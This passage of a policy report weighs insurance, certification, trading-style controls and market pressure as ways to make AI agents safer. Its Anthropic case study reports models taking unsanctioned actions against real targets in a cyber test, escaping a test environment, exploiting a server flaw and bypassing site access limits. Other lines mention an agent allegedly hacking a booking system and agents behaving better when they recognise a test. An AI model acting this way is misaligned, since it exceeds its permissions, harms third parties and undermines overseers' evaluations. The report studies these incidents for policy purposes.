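Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes insurers bringing in lawyers soon after a breach to keep investigators' findings out of court. The lawyers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, so insurers lost information they needed to set better conditions.

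Cyber insurance has nevertheless been profitable. In 2017, the year of two notorious global attacks, claims came to about 32% of premiums, according to Trout. When ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. This shows that insurers can stay solvent by adjusting prices across the market, but not that they make their customers safer.

Research on ransomware, in which attackers lock or steal data and demand payment, gives some evidence of moral hazard. The University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware* describes an analysis of 481 attacks recorded by the Dutch police and a company that helps victims recover. Insured victims were no more likely to pay, but those who did paid up to 2.8 times as much as uninsured victims who paid. Insured companies may have differed from others in ways the analysis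 did not capture. The study also covered only companies that had been attacked, so it cannot show whether insurance affected the number of attacks.

Insurance may help more after an attack than before one. In the theoretical model in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, insured firms usually do less to prevent breaches but more to limit the damage afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

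Evidence from other kinds of insurance is more encouraging. Trout cites a study of US drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than others, and became 30% safer once monitored. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms less careful, but insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, appears to have reduced accidents. The specialist insurer for US nuclear plants has its engineers inspect each plant and bases premiums partly on what they find.

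An AI agent could be easier to monitor than a driver, because software can record every action the agent takes. But the operator would have to share those records with the insurer, and they may include clients' secrets and evidence that victims could use in court.

### AIUC-1 and the first insured agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, is trying to provide the technical testing that most cyber insurers left out. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its standard for agents, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

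Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that an outside audit firm examines the company's evidence once a year, while AIUC runs technical tests every quarter. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC also reviews the standard each quarter, and in January 2026 it added requirements for voice agents. Frequent testing makes it harder for an operator to keep a certificate after switching to a worse model, but the operator can still change the agent the day after a test. An agent might also behave better when it recognises a test.

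In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which supplies voice agents for customer service and sales, announced the first insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The company's agents had undergone 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Many of the tests were modelled on real failures, and some tried to make agents invent information or follow an attacker's hidden instructions. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers financial losses from invented information and data leaks, and that traditional insurers back it.

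ElevenLabs did not announce how many tests its agents failed or what the policy cost. Its customers have deployed more than three million agents, and each customer must complete the remaining requirements to get its own agent certified. One customer obtained certification in four weeks for an agent that answers property enquiries. ElevenLabs said the process had strengthened the agent's security and safety, which suggests that certification can improve an agent as well as assess it. Lower losses from certified agents than from similar uncertified ones would be stronger evidence, but insurers have had little time to make that comparison.

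According to Zeltser, Zack Korman argues that AIUC has conflicts of interest because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. An easy test would bring in more customers. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. Companies seeking AIUC-1 certification also choose their auditor and decide which agent to submit.

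AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. The size of that loss depends on how AIUC splits claims with the traditional insurers behind its policies. As the insurers pay a larger share, AIUC has less reason to test agents strictly, and the insurers have more reason to want strict tests. Both have less reason to care about strict tests if claims take years to arrive. Trout notes that underwriters may underprice such risks to win business now and leave the losses to their successors.

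Certifiers that sell no insurance have even less to lose from a poor assessment. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals to let developers choose and pay their own certifiers. It recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money on the quality of the assessment.

### From silence to exclusion

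Most operators rely on general business policies that insurers wrote before AI agents were common. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) uses the term "silent AI" for risks that a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites an estimate from the report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that such policies may contain more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents. Some in the industry think the report's warnings are overstated and point out that AIUC, which led the report, would profit from demand for specialist cover.

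Insurers are now adding explicit wording about AI to policies that previously did not mention it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policies for US insurers, made exclusions for generative AI available from 1 January 2026. Insurers can use them to remove coverage for AI-related injury, property damage and advertising harm from general liability policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. Insurers do not always use the exclusions once approved, and AIG says it has no current plans to apply its own.

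Some exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. By July 2026, ISO was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents. Other insurers explicitly cover AI. CFC, for example, added such cover to seven types of policy in June 2026.

### What a refusal tells an operator

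A premium gives an operator an outside estimate of its risk. If an insurer charges $100,000 a year for $1 million of cover, it presumably expects to pay less than that in claims. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the agent may be dangerous, the insurer may be unable to judge it, or the insurer may already have too many customers who use the same model. An operator can respond by lowering the agent's spending limit or requiring a person to approve large payments, but neither would help if the insurer objected to the shared model.

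CSIS argues that many businesses effectively cannot do what they cannot insure, partly because customers often demand proof of insurance. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect fears that AI will be uninsurable to prove exaggerated, since existing policies pay some AI claims and a specialist market should develop. CSIS wants governments to license independent bodies to verify AI systems for insurers. Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS report, developed this idea.

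Losing insurance can make an operator more careful if it can afford to pay claims, because it then bears the full loss and the moral hazard of being insured disappears. An operator with few assets may instead keep operating uninsured and leave its victims unpaid. A blanket exclusion also removes the chance to earn a lower premium by choosing a better-trained model.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments can require operators to buy insurance that they would not buy voluntarily. For the operator whose agent could ruin a cold store of medicines, full cover would cost at least $500,000 a year, fifty times the operator's own expected loss without insurance. If the law required full cover and the insurer based the premium on risk, the $100,000 safeguard would reduce the premium by at least $400,000. Compulsory insurance would solve the judgment-proof problem in this case if an insurer could assess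 the safeguard and was willing to sell the policy.

Trout argues that the design of an insurance requirement matters greatly. If many developers and operators had to buy about $100 million of coverage for a wide range of harms, insurers would probably spend little effort on each customer and exclude catastrophes where they could. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries, so no outsider would have a stake in their safety.

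Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to insure against named catastrophic risks, for $2 billion or more, and would forbid them to insure through their own subsidiaries. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums of 6–10% of the coverage limit for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, and expects insurers to be mostly unwilling to cover much more than $500 million. Developers might therefore have to form a jointly owned insurer, or the government might have to make existing insurers share the risk.

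US nuclear power offers a model for insuring AI agents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator carries private insurance, the whole industry pays into a second layer after a large accident, and the federal government backs both layers. CSIS points out that nuclear insurers deal with about a hundred reactors at known sites, while thousands of companies may use a single AI model in their operations. For AI, it would be much harder to decide which losses counted as one accident.

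Even a $2 billion policy would cover only 2% of a $100 billion catastrophe. If such an event had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a safety measure that halved the chance would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but reduce the insurer's expected payouts by only $1 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to demand the measure if it cost the developer $10 million, even though it would be well worth that price. Noema's essay proposes punitive damages for uninsurable risks, but a court could collect them only from a company that could still pay.

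Schwarcz and Wolff prefer rules that apply before harm occurs, such as compulsory audits, tests and incident reports. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price individual developers' risks, but expects a government agency to face similar difficulties. Compulsory incident reports would give both regulators and insurers data on failures that companies now have reasons to hide.

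## Lessons from the regulation of trading algorithms

Stock markets already have the kind of rules that Schwarcz and Wolff want for AI, which require precautions before anything goes wrong. For decades, trading firms have used software that buys and sells without a person approving each order. When the software makes a mistake, the firm loses its own money, often within minutes. If fear of loss were enough to make companies careful with autonomous software, it should have worked for trading firms.

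### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012, the broker Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its main programs, SMARS, split orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. On 1 August, SMARS sent millions of unintended orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, traced the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

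The old code, called Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

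From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. In one attempt to fix the problem while SMARS kept trading, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

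In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which left it with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and short positions of another $3.15 billion. Unwinding these positions cost it more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors also traded at distorted prices. The following July, Knight's parent company merged with another trading company.

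### Why the fear of loss was not enough

Suppose having a second technician check the servers would have cost $200 in staff time. With $460 million at stake, the check was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the disaster by at least 1 in 2.3 million. A firm that had done this calculation would have made the check.

When Knight reviewed its controls in 2011, it listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that Knight weighed the risk and accepted it. Becker's condition compares a gain with an expected loss, so it works only if someone has considered the loss.

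Knight learned little from an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. The operator of a purchasing agent could make the same mistake by blocking one fraudulent supplier without asking why the agent treated it as legitimate.

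Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where its unexplained trades collected, but nothing enforced it, so the software kept sending orders after the account passed the limit. The screen that staff used to watch the firm's positions did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of what it had already lost. A much larger penalty might not have helped. A fine can give managers a reason to test their software, but the risk of trading losses had already given Knight's managers a far stronger one, and they still missed the problem.

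### What regulators require

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), known as the Market Access Rule, applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The broker's systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep the financial limits under its own control so that customers cannot raise them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

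Knight had been subject to the rule for about a year before its failure and had concluded that it complied. Its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this was different from certifying that its controls did comply. Self-assessment is weak because people who have overlooked a risk once are likely to overlook it again. The SEC penalized Knight only after the failure, and this was the first penalty under the rule (SEC, 2013).

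Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to test a trading algorithm away from the live market, get a designated person's approval before using it, and cap the value and number of its orders in advance. Firms must also assess their own compliance every year and check that their systems can handle twice the busiest traffic of the previous six months. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU.

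While an algorithm runs, the firm's systems must block orders that are too large or too far from the expected price. They must also switch off a strategy after it has run a set number of times and keep it off until a member of staff turns it back on. This limit on repeated runs might have stopped Power Peg within seconds. The trader and an independent risk team must both watch for disorderly trading, and alerts must arrive within five seconds.

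Firms also need a kill function, which immediately cancels any or all of their unfilled orders but cannot reverse completed trades. To cancel orders selectively, a firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each one. If a firm's own controls fail, an exchange's circuit breaker may still pause trading when prices move too far too fast.

### One order, eight controls

An error at Citigroup shows where each of these controls acts. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. The software created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, traced the order through Citigroup's systems in a *Final Notice* (2024).

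| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Warnings at order entry | The trader overrode every warning that allowed it |
| Hard blocks at order entry, which traders cannot override | Stopped $248 billion |
| Final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Blocks in the electronic trading system | Stopped seven orders worth about $7 billion |
| Algorithm that spread sales over the day | Sent only small parts of each order to the market at a time |
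| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Alerts to monitoring staff | Nobody told the trader |
| Cancellation | The trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes |

By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, which a bank of its size could easily absorb. A firm's own losses do not include what other investors lose by selling at a briefly depressed price, which is one reason not to rely on those losses to discipline it.

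The warnings failed partly because of their design. A single window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. An AI agent could read them all in a second, but the toner experiment showed that reading a warning does not guarantee obeying it. A limit that the agent cannot override is safer.

Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important hard block, a limit on the total value of a basket of shares. Its New York desk had introduced one in May 2013, nine months after Knight's failure. London had a $2 billion limit on each company's shares, but the average holding in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so much of the order passed. Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million.

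The monitoring failed too. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts it should have shown, and the team sent its warning email about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the regulator, which is part of the Bank of England, and Citigroup's own reviewers repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls from 2018 onwards. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its reviewers identified, but not all of them in time. The regulator and another UK authority fined it a total of £61.6 million, more than it had lost on the trades.

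Germany's regulator fined a German Citigroup company €13 million. The company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London, but Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024) reports that the regulator still held it responsible. Under a similar rule, the operator of a shopping agent could not excuse a failure by blaming the company that supplied the agent's safeguards.

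### Do the rules work?

Citigroup's partial controls stopped or suspended most of the order, whereas Knight's router had almost nothing to stop it. But the two cases are a poor test of the rules, because the errors were different and Citigroup might have had some of its controls even without a legal duty.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and self-assessments had improved since a 2018 review. Testing was weaker. Some firms tested their algorithms in too few market conditions, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' tests. Some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. The FCA required two of the firms to attest formally to their progress, according to its *Information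 on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

The crash in Nordic share prices on the day of Citigroup's error prompted EU regulators to carry out a similar exercise in 2024. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, reports that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that the controls varied and were not always robust.

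These reviews show whether firms have the required controls, not whether markets have become more stable. Enforcement cases are no better a measure of stability, because errors that controls block rarely become public. To estimate the rules' effect on stability, researchers would have to compare sudden price swings before and after the rules took effect and allow for other changes, such as faster trading and new safeguards at exchanges.

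### What supervisors expect from AI

ESMA applies the EU's trading rules to AI, although the rules do not mention it. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after retraining its machine-learning components, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. Firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which may be difficult with a language model.

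Advanced AI does not yet appear to control much trading. In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms were not yet using generative AI or AI agents in ways that endangered the whole financial system, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Seers (2026) reports a survey in which 52% of finance firms said they already used AI agents, although trading firms mostly gave them lower-risk tasks.

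Supervisors worry particularly about herding, in which many agents react to the same news in the same way. Suppose 1,000 firms use agents built on one model, and each agent may sell $5 million of shares. If every agent sells its full amount at once, the total is $5 billion, more than three times what Citigroup sold by mistake, and no firm's controls detect anything unusual. Computer Weekly reports that the Bank of England is therefore running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents cause herding.

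Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed possible remedies in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*. One is a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Another, quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, is to include public policy goals in the agents' objectives. This would work through training or instructions. A regulator could use both remedies, since the kill switch would work whatever the agents were trained to do.

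Kill switches have limits. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record concerns among its advisers that agents may act too quickly for people to intervene, and that switching off a system could interrupt essential services such as payments.

### What agent commerce lacks

Trading rules depend on features of stock markets that are often missing when agents buy goods and services.

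| Feature | Regulated share trading | Agent commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Brokers can trace each order to a client or trader | Some agents have verified operators, others are anonymous |
| Price | A current market price exists for most shares | Easy to find for toner, hard for a translation or legal advice |
| Ability to halt | An exchange can pause all trading on it | Banks and card networks can block only their own payments |
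| Records | Firms log orders, trades and changes to software | Records may omit what the user asked for |

Some controls can work without these features. A purchasing system could refuse a second identical order within an hour, which would stop an agent that keeps retrying because it has not seen the first confirmation. For standard goods, it could also reject any price far from recent ones. Such a check could have blocked the mispriced cryptocurrency trades in the *Quoine* case.

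Agents that delegate work need limits on total spending as well as on each purchase. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) requires a similar check when an algorithm splits an order, because 100 small orders can each be acceptable and still add up to far too much. It also warns traders not to evade a hard block by splitting an order. A shopping agent could evade a per-purchase limit in the same way.

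Stopping an agent is also harder in commerce than on an exchange. Once a broker cancels its unfilled orders, the state of its trades is clear. An agent halfway through organising a conference may have paid for the hall but not the catering, and somebody has to finish or cancel the rest. The EU's trading rules address this problem for algorithms by requiring firms to plan how to shut one down without causing disorder and how to manage any orders left open.

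Even in share trading, order limits do not catch misconduct that looks like normal business, such as collusion between pricing algorithms or trading on inside information. The EU rules require separate surveillance for market manipulation. This surveillance relies on complete records of orders and trades, which agent commerce often lacks.

### Would such rules favour large companies?

Many of these controls cost about the same for a small firm as for a large one. If testing and independent monitoring cost $300,000 a year, they would take 30% of revenue for an operator that earns $1 million, but only 0.03% for one that earns $1 billion. Small operators might leave the market, which would give buyers fewer agents to choose from. The remaining agents might also be more alike, which would make herding worse. The FCA found that larger trading firms generally had the most thorough self-assessments,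 which is consistent with compliance being easier for them.

But even large firms such as Knight and Citigroup can be careless, and their errors moved prices because they could trade so much. An agent that can spend only $100 a day cannot do comparable damage, whoever runs it.

The trading rules reduce the burden on small firms. EU firms can adapt many of their arrangements to the scale and complexity of their business. Small traders can also reach the market through a broker, which must run its own checks on their orders and can spread the cost over many clients. A bank or payment company could do the same for small operators of shopping agents. Those operators would then depend on a company that could easily refuse to serve them, as JPMorgan's ban on outside agents shows. Regulators could limit this dependence by requiring payment companies to publish their conditions for access and exempting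 agents with very low spending limits from the more expensive tests.

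## Whether customers and investors discipline AI developers

The rules for trading algorithms fall mainly on the firm that runs the software. An AI agent also depends on its model's developer, which may never deal with the people the agent affects. Customers and investors can still pressure the developer. If a purchasing agent keeps ordering the wrong toner, the business using it may leave the operator, and the operator may switch to another developer's model. Large buyers may demand test results before they sign a contract. Investors who expect lower sales will pay less for the developer's shares. Any of these gives the developer a reason to retrain the model or restrict what it can do.

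Buyers can discipline AI developers only if they can tell a safe model from an unsafe one and bear the harm that an unsafe one causes.

### How much of the loss reaches the developer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to one model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost. The developer still gains from safety because agencies will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents, but each agency negotiates its own fee and keeps part of the benefit.

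Suppose extra safety training would cost the developer $6 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. The training is worth doing because the $10 million in savings exceeds the cost. But if the developer can recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it loses $1 million on the training and will skip it.

The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents can take customers from its rivals. In the model, a legal minimum level of safety raises this investment, though a strict minimum could make the developer leave the market. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophes.

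### When buyers cannot see safety

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. The same argument applies to AI agents. Suppose a careful developer's agent is worth $100 a month to a buyer and costs $80 to supply, while a careless developer's agent is worth $40 and costs $20. If buyers can tell them apart, both will sell. If they can't, and half the agents on offer are careless, buyers will pay at most the average value of $70. The careful developer would lose $10 a month on each agent at that price, so it withdraws. Buyers then expect a careless agent and pay no more than $40, and the careful agent stays off the market even though many buyers would pay $90 for it if they could identify it.

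Buyers of AI models soon notice if an agent writes code that doesn't run. They are much less likely to notice if it breaks into a website once in 10,000 tasks or behaves better when it recognises a test.

Publishing safety records can help. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings. It also cites AI companies that narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public.

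Published incidents can also mislead buyers. A developer that searches millions of its own transcripts for misconduct will find more of it than one that does not look. Customers who avoid the developer with the longest list of incidents give the others a reason to stop looking. Independent testers can reduce this problem by giving several developers' models the same task.

### When the harm falls on someone else

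A well-informed buyer may still choose an agent that harms other people. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If so, the user had little reason to complain, and the person who lost the place was not the developer's customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of problem a market failure, because the cost of developing a product does not include the harm it does to third parties.

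Investors can ignore such harm too. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose agents value both the firm's profit and a score that is useless to the firm's owner, such as a passing test result obtained without doing the work. In this model, prices provide some discipline. When agents divert computing power to the useless task, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the agents' remaining useful work more profitable, which draws some computing power back to it.

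But in the model, diversion across the economy also raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. This risk makes useful work less rewarding, so agents divert more. Each investor is too small to affect the overall risk and takes it as given, so in the version with one industry, investors may build too much AI capacity. With two industries, they can build too little in one of them, so a general tax on AI capacity would not necessarily help. The discipline also depends on the agents caring about profit.

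### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic is a test case for these ideas because reports of misconduct by its models appeared while it was growing quickly and preparing to go public.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US Department of War, a large Anthropic customer, said it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models after a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude.

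In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a software developer refused the malicious code and that the institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 without the safety classifiers built into its generally available model, Fable 5, and only by invitation, so most customers did not use Mythos 5.

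Anthropic also reviewed four incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. The company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, in which Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site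 Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Later that month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models. More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reads this as a sign of possible action under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

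Anthropic's securities filing, made public in October, lists 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that these include the Pentagon, the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing devotes little space to risks to the public.

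The table separates the main responses by the pressure that most visibly preceded them.

| Response | Visible pressure |
|---|---|
| Department of War moves its work to other models | A customer's dispute with Anthropic over military use |
| Anthropic adds a classifier to its test environments | Incidents in its own evaluations |
| Anthropic cuts web access in internal evaluations | Its own review of Claude's actions |
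| FTC and state attorneys general seek evidence | Regulators' own powers |
| Anthropic describes its risks to investors | Securities law and the planned share sale |

None of these responses clearly followed from customers leaving over misconduct, but Anthropic was under several pressures at once when it cut web access. Outside researchers had already criticised its models' conduct, the FTC's investigation was under way, and the company was preparing its share sale. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for disclosure of safety incidents, and warned that agent failures could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers. Anthropic presents its October disclosure as part of a policy of reporting more often. Investors' concerns could also have encouraged the disclosure, and large customers may have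 complained privately.

### Revenue after the incidents

Anthropic's revenue kept rising through the third quarter, when the UK test and the company's first reports on its own incidents occurred. Martin Cid Magazine reports revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter and an expected $10.9 billion in the second, and the company's securities filing gives $17 billion for the third. On these figures, growth slowed from more than 100% in the second quarter to roughly 50% in the third, but fast-growing companies often slow as they get larger. The October disclosure came too late to affect these figures.

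These totals cannot show how many customers left or how much more Anthropic would have sold without the incidents. Losing 5% of its business would have cost Anthropic roughly $900 million in the third quarter, but the growth could still have hidden that loss.

Investors' expectations also stayed high. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reported on 6 September that a prediction market gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading, compared with $965 billion at its last funding round. The bettors could easily have given more weight to rapid sales growth than to concern about safety.

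The Department of War's departure shows that a large customer can move much of its work to other models within months, but it is weak evidence of how often customers switch over safety. A better test would compare operators' spending on a model before and after a safety incident with their spending on rival models, allowing for new releases and price changes. Customers can also discourage safety by leaving when a developer refuses a dangerous use.

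### How share prices react to AI failures

Evidence about investors is somewhat more systematic. Event studies compare a company's share price with what the wider market would predict. Write *R* for the company's return on a given day and *Rm* for the market's return. The researcher uses earlier data to estimate the company's usual return, α, and its sensitivity to the market, β. Then

abnormal return = *R* − (α + β*Rm*).

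If a share falls 3% on a day when researchers would expect a 1% fall based on the market's movement, its abnormal return is −2%. They attribute this extra fall to the incident if no other important news came out at the same time.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, and small companies lost proportionally more. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. This order is consistent with markets responding most when paying customers bear the harm, since inaccurate answers affect customers directly, while unfair decisions often affect other people.

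Two smaller studies reached very different results. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found an average abnormal loss of 21.04%, but it examined only five US firms, so one very bad case could dominate the average. *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence* (Chinchankar, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, examined news of biased AI at ten large US technology companies and found no consistent, statistically significant reaction. With such a small sample, it could easily have missed a modest effect. Losses are also harder to detect at large companies. An incident that costs $100 million reduces the value of a $1 trillion company by only 0.01%, which ordinary daily price movements would hide.

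Investors may also judge how well companies manage risk before anything goes wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compared US firms with high and low ESG scores, which rate how companies handle environmental, social and governance risks. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, low-scoring firms underperformed high-scoring ones by four percentage points, after adjusting for how much AI might raise their productivity. The effect was strongest for social risks such as data privacy.

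Low-scoring firms with high exposure to AI then outperformed in 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as compensation for holding riskier shares, which would mean that careless firms pay more to raise money. But investors may instead have overreacted at first. The study excluded technology firms, so it concerns companies that adopt AI, not the developers of their models.

### What investors learn from companies

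Investors cannot rely on company filings to learn about AI failures. US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 publicly reported incidents to 21 listed companies and searched their filings from the year after each incident. The companies specifically disclosed only four of the incidents, and for another three they disclosed only a legal consequence. The few detailed disclosures mostly involved financial losses or legal action, including a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and one of $478 million at General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise.

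Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies had warned of the type of risk involved in 1,901 incidents for which filings existed before and after the event. Companies disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

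The share of incidents in which companies failed to disclose the relevant type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But investors can learn little from a general warning about whether a company's systems are getting safer. The study relied on language models to classify the incidents and filings, although human reviewers largely agreed with the classifications. It also excluded private companies such as OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

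### Liability and the race for customers

According to Axios, liability may be one of the strongest incentives for preventing harm, because it gives companies a financial reason to test their systems before release. Liability also covers harm to people who are not customers. Ryan Calo, a law professor, expects US courts to require proof of negligence in most cases, but thinks that standard can still push developers towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security.

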